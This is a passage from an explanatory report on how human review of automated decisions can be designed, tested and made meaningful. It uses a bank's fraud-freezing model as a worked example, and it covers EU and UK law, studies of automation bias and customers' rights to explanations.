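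Suppose the bank is choosing between two screens. On the first, the model freezes an account only after an analyst presses "approve", and on the second, it freezes the account after ten minutes unless an analyst presses "stop". An attentive analyst might freeze the same accounts with either screen. But if all the analysts are in a meeting, the first screen leaves every account the model has picked open to thieves, while the second locks out any innocent customers among them. Baum and Laux note that an older scale of automation puts these designs on neighbouring steps, as if they differed only in degree.

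The two screens also meet different legal tests. A freeze that goes ahead because nobody looked at it in time is solely automated, so the bank needs a gate to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 of the AI Act, where it applies, requires people who are prepared and able to notice problems and intervene. A switch can meet this requirement without anyone acting on each case.

Baum and Laux correctly argue that a well-designed switch may protect people better than a gate whose reviewer approves everything, but this compares a good switch with a bad gate. The bank can't satisfy Article 22 with such a gate, because regulators already refuse to count a token approval as meaningful human involvement.

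A person who approves individual decisions and also monitors the system for failure has a conflict of interest. If a bank analyst approves every freeze and is also responsible for noticing that the model has deteriorated, reporting the problem means admitting that many of their own approvals were wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers of oversight. At the bank, analysts would check single freezes, a model specialist would look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer would check that both follow the law.

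### Reviewing every case or only the uncertain ones

Reviewing every case is the simplest design, and it gives every customer the same chance of being heard. But "every case" could mean all 50,000 flagged accounts or only the 8,100 that the model proposes to freeze. At 20 minutes each, the first would take about 16,700 hours a year and the second 2,700. (The 15 minutes assumed earlier covered reading the file; 20 leaves time to phone the customer as well.)

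Selective referral sends people only the cases where the model is uncertain. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds to select these cases. Suppose a model estimates the probability that an account is fraudulent. The system leaves the account open if the probability is below the lower threshold, freezes it if the probability is above the upper one, and refers it to a person if the probability is in between.

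If the model always chooses the more likely answer, its chance of being wrong is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. This chance is 5% when *p* is 95%, and is highest, at 50%, when *p* is 50%. If people have time to review only a fixed number of cases, they should therefore review those with *p* closest to 50%.

Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are always right and that both kinds of error matter equally. The bank can't assume either. In its test, reviewers overturned 40% of wrongful freezes but also 10% of correct ones. A wrongful freeze does €500 of harm, a missed fraud costs €2,000, and 20 minutes of an analyst's time costs about €13. Reviewing a proposed freeze is therefore worthwhile when:

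0.4 × (1 − *p*) × €500 − 0.1 × *p* × €2,000 > €13

The first term is the harm that review prevents, and the second is the cost of the fraud it lets through. The condition holds when *p* is below about 47%. With these figures, freezing an account without review is worthwhile only when *p* is above 20%, so analysts would review the proposals between 20% and 47% and the model would handle the rest without review. If a wrongful freeze did €700 of harm, the upper limit would rise to about 56%.

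These limits are reliable only if *p* is accurate (for example, about 30% of the accounts with a *p* of 30% are fraudulent) and the reviewers' average success rates also hold for uncertain cases. The bank would have to check both.

The right limit also changes during the day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of referring a case depends on how busy the reviewers are. If a long queue raised the effective cost of one more review to €50, because other customers had to wait, the upper limit would fall to 37.5%. Adjusting the limit this way uses the analysts' time well, but a customer with a *p* of 40% would get a human decision when the queue was short and an automatic freeze when it was long. The bank would also need a legal basis for every freeze that no analyst had reviewed first.

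The share of cases a system refers does not measure quality because, as *READY or Not* (2026) points out, it does not show what happens to those cases afterwards.

Referral can make reviewers perform worse. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three referral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training scans. When set to refer about 10% of all scans, the methods referred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

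The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures showed them, but only 62% when 90% did. The most likely explanation is that after giving the same answer many times in a row, people began to doubt themselves and switched to the wrong one, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. At the bank, an analyst who had just rejected eight freezes in a row might approve the ninth because so many innocent customers in succession seemed unlikely.

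People paid a small sum to sort galaxies online without feedback are very different from trained analysts with a telephone. Still, Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the referred cases may be an uneven mix, and doing so would cost the bank almost nothing.

### Letting only a person refuse

Another design lets the machine approve but leaves refusals to people, so reviewers spend their time on the decisions that hurt the affected person most. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), a health insurer's AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. The insurer must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal.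 If the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health, the insurer must decide within 72 hours of receiving the information it needs.

The prohibition doesn't mention approvals. But the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, so an insurer that fully automated its approvals would be relying on a generous interpretation of the law.

A one-sided rule is weaker if the reviewer's employer profits from refusals. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes WISeR, a plan in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Technology companies would use AI to help check whether treatments qualified for payment, and licensed clinicians would have to review every denial. But the companies would receive a share of the savings from their reviews, so a clinician who overturned a denial would reduce the company's income. The payments would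 also depend on performance measures, which could offset this incentive if they penalised wrongful denials heavily enough.

A machine can also refuse people without formally rejecting anyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model for distributing humanitarian aid that is allowed to queue households for human review but not to reject them. The model has not yet been trained on real data. If an agency has money for only 1,000 households, the household in 5,000th place has in effect been refused. California's law partly addresses this problem because it covers delay as well as denial.

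At the bank, the one-sided rule would let the model leave a flagged account open but require an analyst for every freeze. This is the review option the bank has already tested. It protects innocent customers but works less well for fraud than for health insurance, because leaving an account open can also harm the customer.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees the model's output first may struggle to consider other answers. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and others, in which people who were shown the model's prediction on a referred case moved their answers towards it. The bank could hide the score until the analyst has read the file and recorded a provisional verdict. If the verdict and the score conflicted, a second analyst could decide. A similar procedure outperformed AI advice in simulations by Berger and colleagues.

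Hiding the score achieves little if analysts see only proposed freezes, because they know the model recommended freezing every account in the queue. The bank could mix in flagged accounts that the model would leave open. If these made up one in five cases, analysts would have 2,025 more cases to review each year, which would take 675 hours. They would also catch some of the frauds the model misses.

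Baum and Laux suggest testing independence by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. An analyst who phones the customer and reads the payment history would pass. They contrast this with an intensive care clinician who has used an AI warning system for so long that it has changed how they recognise danger. That clinician may judge danger by the system's criteria even when overriding it, and hiding a score can't undo years of habit. To stay independent, the bank's analysts would need regular work on cases that the model hadn't selected.

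### Adding a second reviewer

The EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification requires both people to confirm a match. A bank that adds a second reviewer has to choose what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each analyst separately rejects 40% of wrongful freezes and 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to approve a freeze would stop 64% of wrongful freezes and 19% of correct ones, while requiring both to reject it would stop only 16% and 1%.

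| Arrangement | Wrongful freezes prevented | Frauds let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One analyst | 1,440 | 450 |
| Two analysts, and either can reject the freeze | 2,304 | 855 |
| Two analysts, and both must agree to reject it | 576 | 45 |

Letting either analyst reject the freeze protects innocent customers better, and it matches the biometric rule. Requiring both to reject it catches far more thieves but leaves most wrongful freezes in place. Like the stadium guards described earlier, the two analysts may make the same mistakes, so both arrangements would perform more like a single analyst than these figures indicate.

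Having two analysts review every proposal would double the work, so the bank could reserve the second analyst for freezes that could do unusual damage, such as one on the account of a firm about to pay its staff.

### What gives a reviewer real power

Crootof and colleagues write that a person might fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without these, the person may become what researchers call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result they couldn't change. A reviewer also needs to be able to disagree without being punished.

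Information has to be usable as well as available. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. A display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

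US rail regulations put more of this burden on designers, who must present information so that operators can understand it and act on it quickly. The bank's analysts need the payment history, the reasons for the flag and the model's error rate at that score. They also need a way to get information that wasn't in the model's input, usually a working phone number for the customer.

Training should cover how the model fails and how to assess a case without it. Shoosmiths describes a 2025 case in which an Austrian court considered whether decisions were solely automated. The court gave weight to training advisers in independent assessment, discussing outcomes with the people affected, keeping records and moderating the decisions. A bank that can produce evidence of these practices has a stronger case than one that has only signatures.

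Authority means that an analyst can reject a freeze without asking a manager. Rejecting a freeze should also take no more effort than approving one. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification, a tired analyst will approve doubtful cases to get through the queue. The bank could ask for a two-sentence explanation for either decision.

Penalties for disagreeing with the model are often unintended. If an analyst rejects a freeze the model recommended and a thief empties the account, the bank can trace the loss to that analyst. If the analyst approves a wrongful freeze, the customer may complain about the bank, and a manager may blame the model. An analyst who understands this will approve nearly everything. The bank should count both kinds of mistake when it assesses analysts, and shouldn't set a target for how often they override the model.

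### How many reviewers the bank needs

Reviewing the 8,100 proposed freezes at 20 minutes each takes 2,700 hours a year. A full-time reviewer who works on cases for six hours a day, 225 days a year, can cover 1,350 hours, so the bank needs two.

If proposals double to 16,200 and the bank hires nobody, the time for each case falls from 20 minutes to 10. Suppose that opening the file and recording the decision take 8 minutes in every case. The time left to read the evidence and phone the customer then falls from 12 minutes to 2, though the bank would still have a record of a person approving every freeze.

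Two reviewers are barely enough even without an increase in cases. The model proposes about 32 freezes a day, averaged over 250 working days. Two reviewers can handle 36 a day, but one can handle only 18. If one goes on holiday for two weeks, about 144 cases pile up. When both are back, they can clear fewer than four old cases a day on top of the new ones, so the backlog lasts about eight weeks. In the meantime, thieves can still reach the accounts awaiting review if these are left open, and innocent customers are locked out if they are frozen. A third reviewer would prevent most of this, though the post would look underused in an annual budget.

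The directors should set a limit on cases per reviewer before the queue grows, and decide what happens when a reviewer reaches it. They could bring in trained staff from another team, or refer only the most uncertain cases and accept the legal consequences. They could also make the model propose fewer freezes, which would let more frauds through. If they do none of these, the analysts will handle the extra cases by reading less of each file.

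### Freezes that can't wait

A 20-minute review comes too late to stop a thief who can empty an account in ten minutes. Baum and Laux discuss a similar problem with a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to intervene. People can still control the brake by setting its sensitivity in advance, provided they can examine how it behaves and change the setting later.

The bank's directors could control immediate freezes in the same way. They would decide how high *p* must be, what a freeze blocks and how long it lasts, and revise those limits as evidence came in. If they allowed immediate freezes only at a *p* of 90% or more, at most about one in ten of those freezes would affect an innocent customer. As in the Uber case, a freeze with a significant effect would still need a valid exception under Article 22.

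Analysts who review a freeze after it takes effect can shorten a wrongful one but cannot prevent it. They should therefore review cases in order of likely harm rather than order of arrival, starting with customers who have rent or wages due.

The two-hour freeze proposed earlier makes the analyst a switch for the first two hours and a gate for any extension. The freeze works only if an analyst is on duty. Keeping one on duty for all 8,760 hours of the year would take between six and seven people, although the cases would occupy only two. One analyst can finish only six cases in two hours, so if a gang attacked 20 accounts at once, 14 would reopen before anyone had looked at them.

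A narrower restriction would need fewer people. Overnight, the model could block only transfers to accounts the customer had never paid before, leaving card payments and standing orders working. The block could then last until the analysts arrived in the morning. Someone trying to pay a deposit to a new landlord at midnight would still have to wait, but most innocent customers would not notice the block.

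## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Analysts with enough time, a telephone and the authority to reject a freeze may still miss most of the model's mistakes. The central criticism of human review is that lawmakers rely on people to catch errors, which people often do badly in experiments. Green makes this criticism in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), the review of 41 policies mentioned earlier.

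Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. An agency can often get around such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and ten of these concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and none defines the term precisely. They suggest that a reviewer should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

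Green found little evidence that human oversight makes decisions better. American judges could override risk scores, and often did so to jail people who were recommended for release. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations didn't help people use an algorithm's predictions well, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

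This isn't very surprising. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That argument is weaker where reviewers know something the algorithm doesn't, as the bank's analysts do once they have spoken to the customer. Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an exception, because they overrode many of their screening tool's errors. So we shouldn't assume that review works, though the evidence doesn't show that it always fails.

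### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people deliberately wrong advice. In a 2023 study that Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The correct suggestions probably raised some scores, so these falls may overstate the harm from wrong advice.

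Language models can have a similar effect. Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People who consulted it overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% right, while people working alone got 45.8% right. People with access were also more confident, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

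Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Doctors whose version of ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate, serious errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

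Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's answer only 67 times. But 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse, so the experts would have done slightly better if they had never switched. The study's automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560) is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts accepted a larger share of the wrong advice.

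*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Only 143 of 1,592 members of the public (9.0%) and 3.9% of the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

These rates are probably lower partly because people in both experiments had given their own answer before they saw the advice, and partly because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Thirteen studies are too few to settle this, and the radiologists are a clear counterexample,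 but experiments on online workers probably exaggerate the problem for trained analysts.

### What helped and what did not

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 238 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but overrode 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in a group without pay or feedback. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback, because the same people got both.

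Feedback seems to help people a great deal in judging which models to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one only 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, so people could not tell which model to trust. The bank's analysts often lack feedback too. An analyst who approves a wrongful freeze may never hear that the customer was innocent.

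People in these experiments also answered the questions before talking with the model, so deciding first only partly protects against being persuaded by a model. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than a statement of the answer alone. The bank should therefore test its analysts again if it replaces a score with a chatbot that gives arguments for each proposed freeze.

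According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can quickly check the explanation "this customer has never paid this account before" against the payment history, but would find a list of 40 weighted factors much harder to check. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, which supports hiding the score until the analyst has recorded a provisional verdict.

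The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. This supports making a freeze as easy to reject as to approve.

Warnings about particular cases may help reviewers catch errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors assessed six invented cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9,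 so the true gain could be small. The traffic light would mislead doctors whenever the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

The effects of time pressure are less clear. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made Shaw and Nave's participants less accurate, but it didn't reliably change how well they could tell right advice from wrong. In the tissue study, time pressure left the rate of harmful changes at about 7% but made the experts' errors larger.

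### Planting cases in real work

The bank can't learn from these experiments how well its own analysts perform, so it has to test them. Airports already test their security screeners. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags during ordinary shifts. After the screener responds or misses the threat, a message explains that it was fake, and the software records the result. Screeners see so few real bombs that without the fake ones nobody could measure how many they would miss.

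The bank could do something similar with old cases. It would take flagged accounts that it has since investigated thoroughly, change the names and dates, and put them in the queue as proposed freezes. Some should be accounts of innocent customers, so freezing them would be an error, and others should be accounts of customers who confirmed a theft. If every planted case were an error, an analyst who rejected every freeze would get a perfect score. The bank would also have to make sure no decision on a planted case affected a real account.

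An analyst's best evidence often comes from calling the customer, but phone calls are harder to fake. A colleague would have to answer a test number and play the customer, using notes from the original call. Without these calls, the test would measure only how well analysts read files.

The planted errors should be a random sample of the model's known errors, because analysts will look better than they are if the data team picks obvious ones. The bank can add a few rare, dangerous cases, such as an error affecting a firm's account on payday, but should report those results separately. It should also record how long each decision takes. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and an analyst who clears an innocent customer after their rent payment has failed hasn't prevented much harm.

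Analysts should know that the bank plants cases, but not which ones. Telling them the right answer afterwards would give them the feedback that ordinary work lacks. If they can recognise the planted files, the results will overstate how well they catch errors, so the bank should check whether they spend longer on those files than on real ones.

An analyst who misses a model's error might have made the same mistake without the model, so the miss alone doesn't prove automation bias. The bank can test for automation bias by showing analysts some flagged accounts without the model's recommendation. Suppose analysts clear 70% of innocent customers when they don't see the recommendation and 40% when they do. Seeing it lowers their success rate by 30 percentage points, so hiding it at first should help. If they clear 40% either way, they need better evidence or training.

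Automation bias also includes overlooking problems that a system fails to flag. If the queue also includes accounts that the model would leave open, as suggested earlier, the bank can plant known frauds among them and count how many the analysts freeze.

The bank should repeat the tests every few months and after each change to the model. It should also run them on its busiest days, since an analyst who catches errors with 20 minutes per case may miss them with 10.

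### Override rates and skill

The bank's reviewers overturn 40% of wrongful freezes and 10% of correct ones. Psychologists combine two such rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart. It rests on a simple model of the reviewer. Each proposed freeze looks more or less doubtful to the analyst, who overturns it if the doubt passes a certain level. Wrongful freezes look more doubtful on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the amount of doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for each. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is:

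d′ = z(share of wrong outputs overturned) − z(share of right outputs overturned)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is about −0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The reviewers' d′ is therefore −0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.03. Someone who couldn't tell wrongful freezes from correct ones would have a d′ of 0.

The reviewers' overall override rate is 23%. Someone who overturned 23% of the freezes at random would have the same rate, but would prevent about 840 wrongful freezes a year instead of the reviewers' 1,440, and let through about 1,050 frauds instead of 450. The override rate alone doesn't show whether review works. The same calculation for Shaw and Nave's participants shows how much they improved with pay and feedback.

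| Reviewers | Wrong outputs overturned | Right outputs overturned | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's analysts | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Someone choosing at random | 23% | 23% | 0 |
| Shaw and Nave, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

Green notes that some European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Very frequent agreement is a good reason to investigate, but setting a target for overrides would be a mistake because analysts could meet it by rejecting freezes at random.

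The bank can also use d′ to separate an analyst's skill from their leniency. Suppose its analysts kept their d′ of 1.03 but wanted stronger evidence before overturning a freeze, so that they overturned 20% of wrongful freezes and 3.1% of correct ones. At the earlier prices of €500 for a wrongful freeze and €2,000 for a missed fraud, they would prevent €360,000 of harm and let through about €280,000 of fraud, a gain of €80,000 before staff costs. The present analysts prevent €720,000 of harm but let through €900,000 of fraud. Review would save money even though the analysts were no more skilled, but 720 more innocent customers a year would have their accounts frozen.

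### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the bank plants 100 errors and its analysts catch 40. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 30% and 50%. With 400 planted errors, the margin would be about 5 points. If the bank also plants 100 correct freezes and the analysts overturn ten, their d′ could plausibly be between 0.6 and 1.4.

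Comparisons need even more cases. If one analyst catches 45 of 100 planted errors and another catches 35, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is more than 13 points, so the bank can't conclude that the first is better. It also couldn't conclude that a team had got worse if its catch rate fell from 40% to 30% between two tests of 100 errors each. Giving each of three analysts 200 planted cases would take 200 hours in total, on top of the 2,700 hours that real cases need each year. The bank could spread the planted cases over a year and use early results to decide what to investigate, but not to discipline anyone.

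### Signs of token review

While planted cases measure reviewers' skill, a company's ordinary records can show that little reviewing is happening. ProPublica, a US news organisation, and The Capitol Forum examined internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A fairly simple algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Where they didn't match, company doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

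One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours' work. At the 20 minutes the bank allows for a freeze, the same claims would take about 40,000 hours, or 30 years for one reviewer spending 1,350 hours a year on cases. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many of these cases they had handled. It also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so a low number of appeals would have been poor evidence that the denials were right.

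Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after patients had received care. Policyholders sued, and a federal judge allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them. In August 2026, the parties asked for more time in a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026). They had yet to argue whether the case can be a class action.

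Time per case is probably the clearest warning sign, but the average can hide rushed reviews. If an analyst approves nine freezes in a minute each and leaves a tenth file open for 191 minutes over lunch and a meeting, the average is 20 minutes. The median is one minute, but just opening a file and recording a decision should take eight.

An override rate near zero is suspicious if the model is often wrong. About 44% of the bank's proposed freezes are wrongful, so an analyst who overturns 1% of them must be missing nearly all the errors. If only 1% were wrongful, the same analyst might be catching every error.

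Identical reasons on hundreds of files suggest the analyst is copying them, though a drop-down menu can also produce them. This sign is becoming less useful because a language model can word each reason differently. The bank should instead check whether the reasons include facts that the model didn't have, such as what the customer said on the phone.

An organisation's beliefs about its own reviewers are weak evidence of whether they catch errors. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of the employers covered by the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the source of the regulator's warning mentioned earlier, thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed otherwise. Blake Morgan, another law firm, says that human involvement was especially slight in shortlisting. A recruiter might interview ten candidates carefully and never look at the 490 the software had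 filtered out. The employers took part voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), so those with worse practices may have stayed away. If they did, the problem is more common than the report suggests.

### Whether weak review is still worth having

Defenders of human review can reply that it deters abuse and keeps someone answerable, even if reviewers miss most errors. They are partly right about abuse. Suppose a manager secretly changed the model's settings to freeze the accounts of five people they disliked. If analysts had an independent 40% chance of catching each freeze, the chance of catching at least one would be 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), and a manager who knew this might not try. But if the analysts approved nearly everything and had only a 1% chance of catching each freeze, the chance of catching at least one would be about 5%. Deterrence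 also does nothing about the model's ordinary mistakes, because the risk of being caught doesn't change how often a model makes them.

The argument about answerability depends on who is held responsible. Green describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people who had used it, and the chief said that a detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies had decided to put such a system into use, Green considers them more responsible than the investigators.

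The bank could make the same mistake by putting an analyst's name on every freeze and blaming that analyst for each wrongful one. An analyst who never opened the file should be held responsible for that. But if the directors know from repeated tests that careful analysts catch only 40% of wrongful freezes, and keep the arrangement anyway, the directors should be held responsible for the wrongful freezes those analysts miss.

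## Explaining decisions, hearing challenges and answering for errors

Suppose one of the bank's customers sends a landlord €4,800 as the deposit on a flat. Her phone has just installed an update, and the bank's software mistakes it for a new phone. At ten past four on a Friday afternoon, the model freezes her account before anyone reviews the case. The rent on her current flat is due on Monday.

She needs to find out what happened and why, have someone review the decision, get the mistake corrected and recover her losses. EU and UK law give her some help at each step.

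| Step | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The bank must tell customers in advance that it makes automated decisions, and must normally tell her that it has blocked her card or online access | The same, and it must also tell her about the automated decision itself |
| Reasons | She can ask how the model used her data | The bank must explain her particular case without waiting for her to ask |
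| Challenge | She can give her side, contest the freeze and have a person intervene | The same |
| Correction | The bank must correct inaccurate data about her | The same |
| Compensation | She can claim for financial loss and distress if the bank broke data protection law | The same |

Payment services law requires the bank to tell her about the block and give its reasons, beforehand if it can and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or another law forbids it. A message in a banking app she can no longer open is useless as notice. A single text message isn't much better, because a thief may have her phone number.

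In the UK, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the reasons must concern the actual decision, so the bank can't just repeat its privacy notice. It should name the factors that contributed, and say whether it profiled her and whether another company's data influenced the result. This guidance is a draft, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

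### What counts as meaningful information

Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what a company has to provide in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that rated her as very creditworthy, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

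An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the agency had calculated in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that test. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated.

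The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the bank's model adds 30 points for a first payment to a new recipient, 25 for an unusually large amount and 25 for a new phone, and freezes the account at 70. Our customer scored 80. With her usual phone she would have scored 55. She knows she hasn't changed phones, so she can see that something is wrong.

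Counterfactuals can also be true but useless. The bank could tell her that a smaller payment would have gone through, but she owed the landlord €4,800. In a realistic model, many changes would have prevented the freeze, so the bank can choose which to mention. It should choose facts that the customer can check or dispute.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, which can mean that the formula stays secret. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

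CK's case shows how slow enforcement can be. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Enforcement can be quicker now that the standard is clearer. In May 2025, according to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling to a credit agency and gave it four weeks to comply.

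### A bad explanation and a good one

Many customers will recognise this kind of letter:

> Your account has been restricted following an automated security review. Our system analyses hundreds of data points to keep our customers safe. For security reasons we are unable to provide further details. Please refer to our privacy notice for more information.

The customer can't dispute any of this, because it contains no facts about her. The bank could write this instead:

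> At 4.10 pm today our fraud detection software froze your account because a €4,800 payment was much larger than your usual payments, you had never paid the recipient before, and our records showed you were using a new phone. It would not have frozen the account if our records had shown your usual phone. No member of staff has looked at your case yet. You can't use your card or send money, and Monday's rent payment will fail unless we lift the freeze first. If you made this payment, or if anything above is wrong, you can call the number on your card at any hour. An analyst who can lift the freeze will review your case within two hours, and you can send evidence, such as your rental agreement. If you still disagree, you can ask for a second analyst, or complain to the ombudsman or the data protection authority.

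The second letter is expensive because the bank has to keep an analyst on duty all weekend to make it true. It also helps thieves a little by revealing that a familiar phone makes a freeze less likely. The bank can limit that risk by leaving out the points and the threshold, and by giving the details only after checking who is asking.

### What the bank may not tell her

Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and EU and UK law prohibit them from tipping off the customer. In the UK, a bank employee who reveals such a report can go to prison for up to two years if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation.

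The prohibition is narrower than the standard letter implies. It protects reports and investigations, so it wouldn't normally stop the bank from telling a customer that someone else may be stealing from her account. But if the bank suspected the customer herself of laundering money and had reported her, it could tell her little more than that her account was restricted and how to complain. She would still have a right to contest the decision, but almost no information to support her challenge.

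A better argument for vague letters is that if the bank sent them only to suspected launderers and gave theft victims a detailed explanation, launderers would soon learn what a vague letter meant. The bank can reduce this problem by using the same short letter for other restrictions, such as those for overdue identity checks, but it probably can't eliminate it. Because the people affected can't examine reasons the bank withholds, an outsider should review a sample of these cases.

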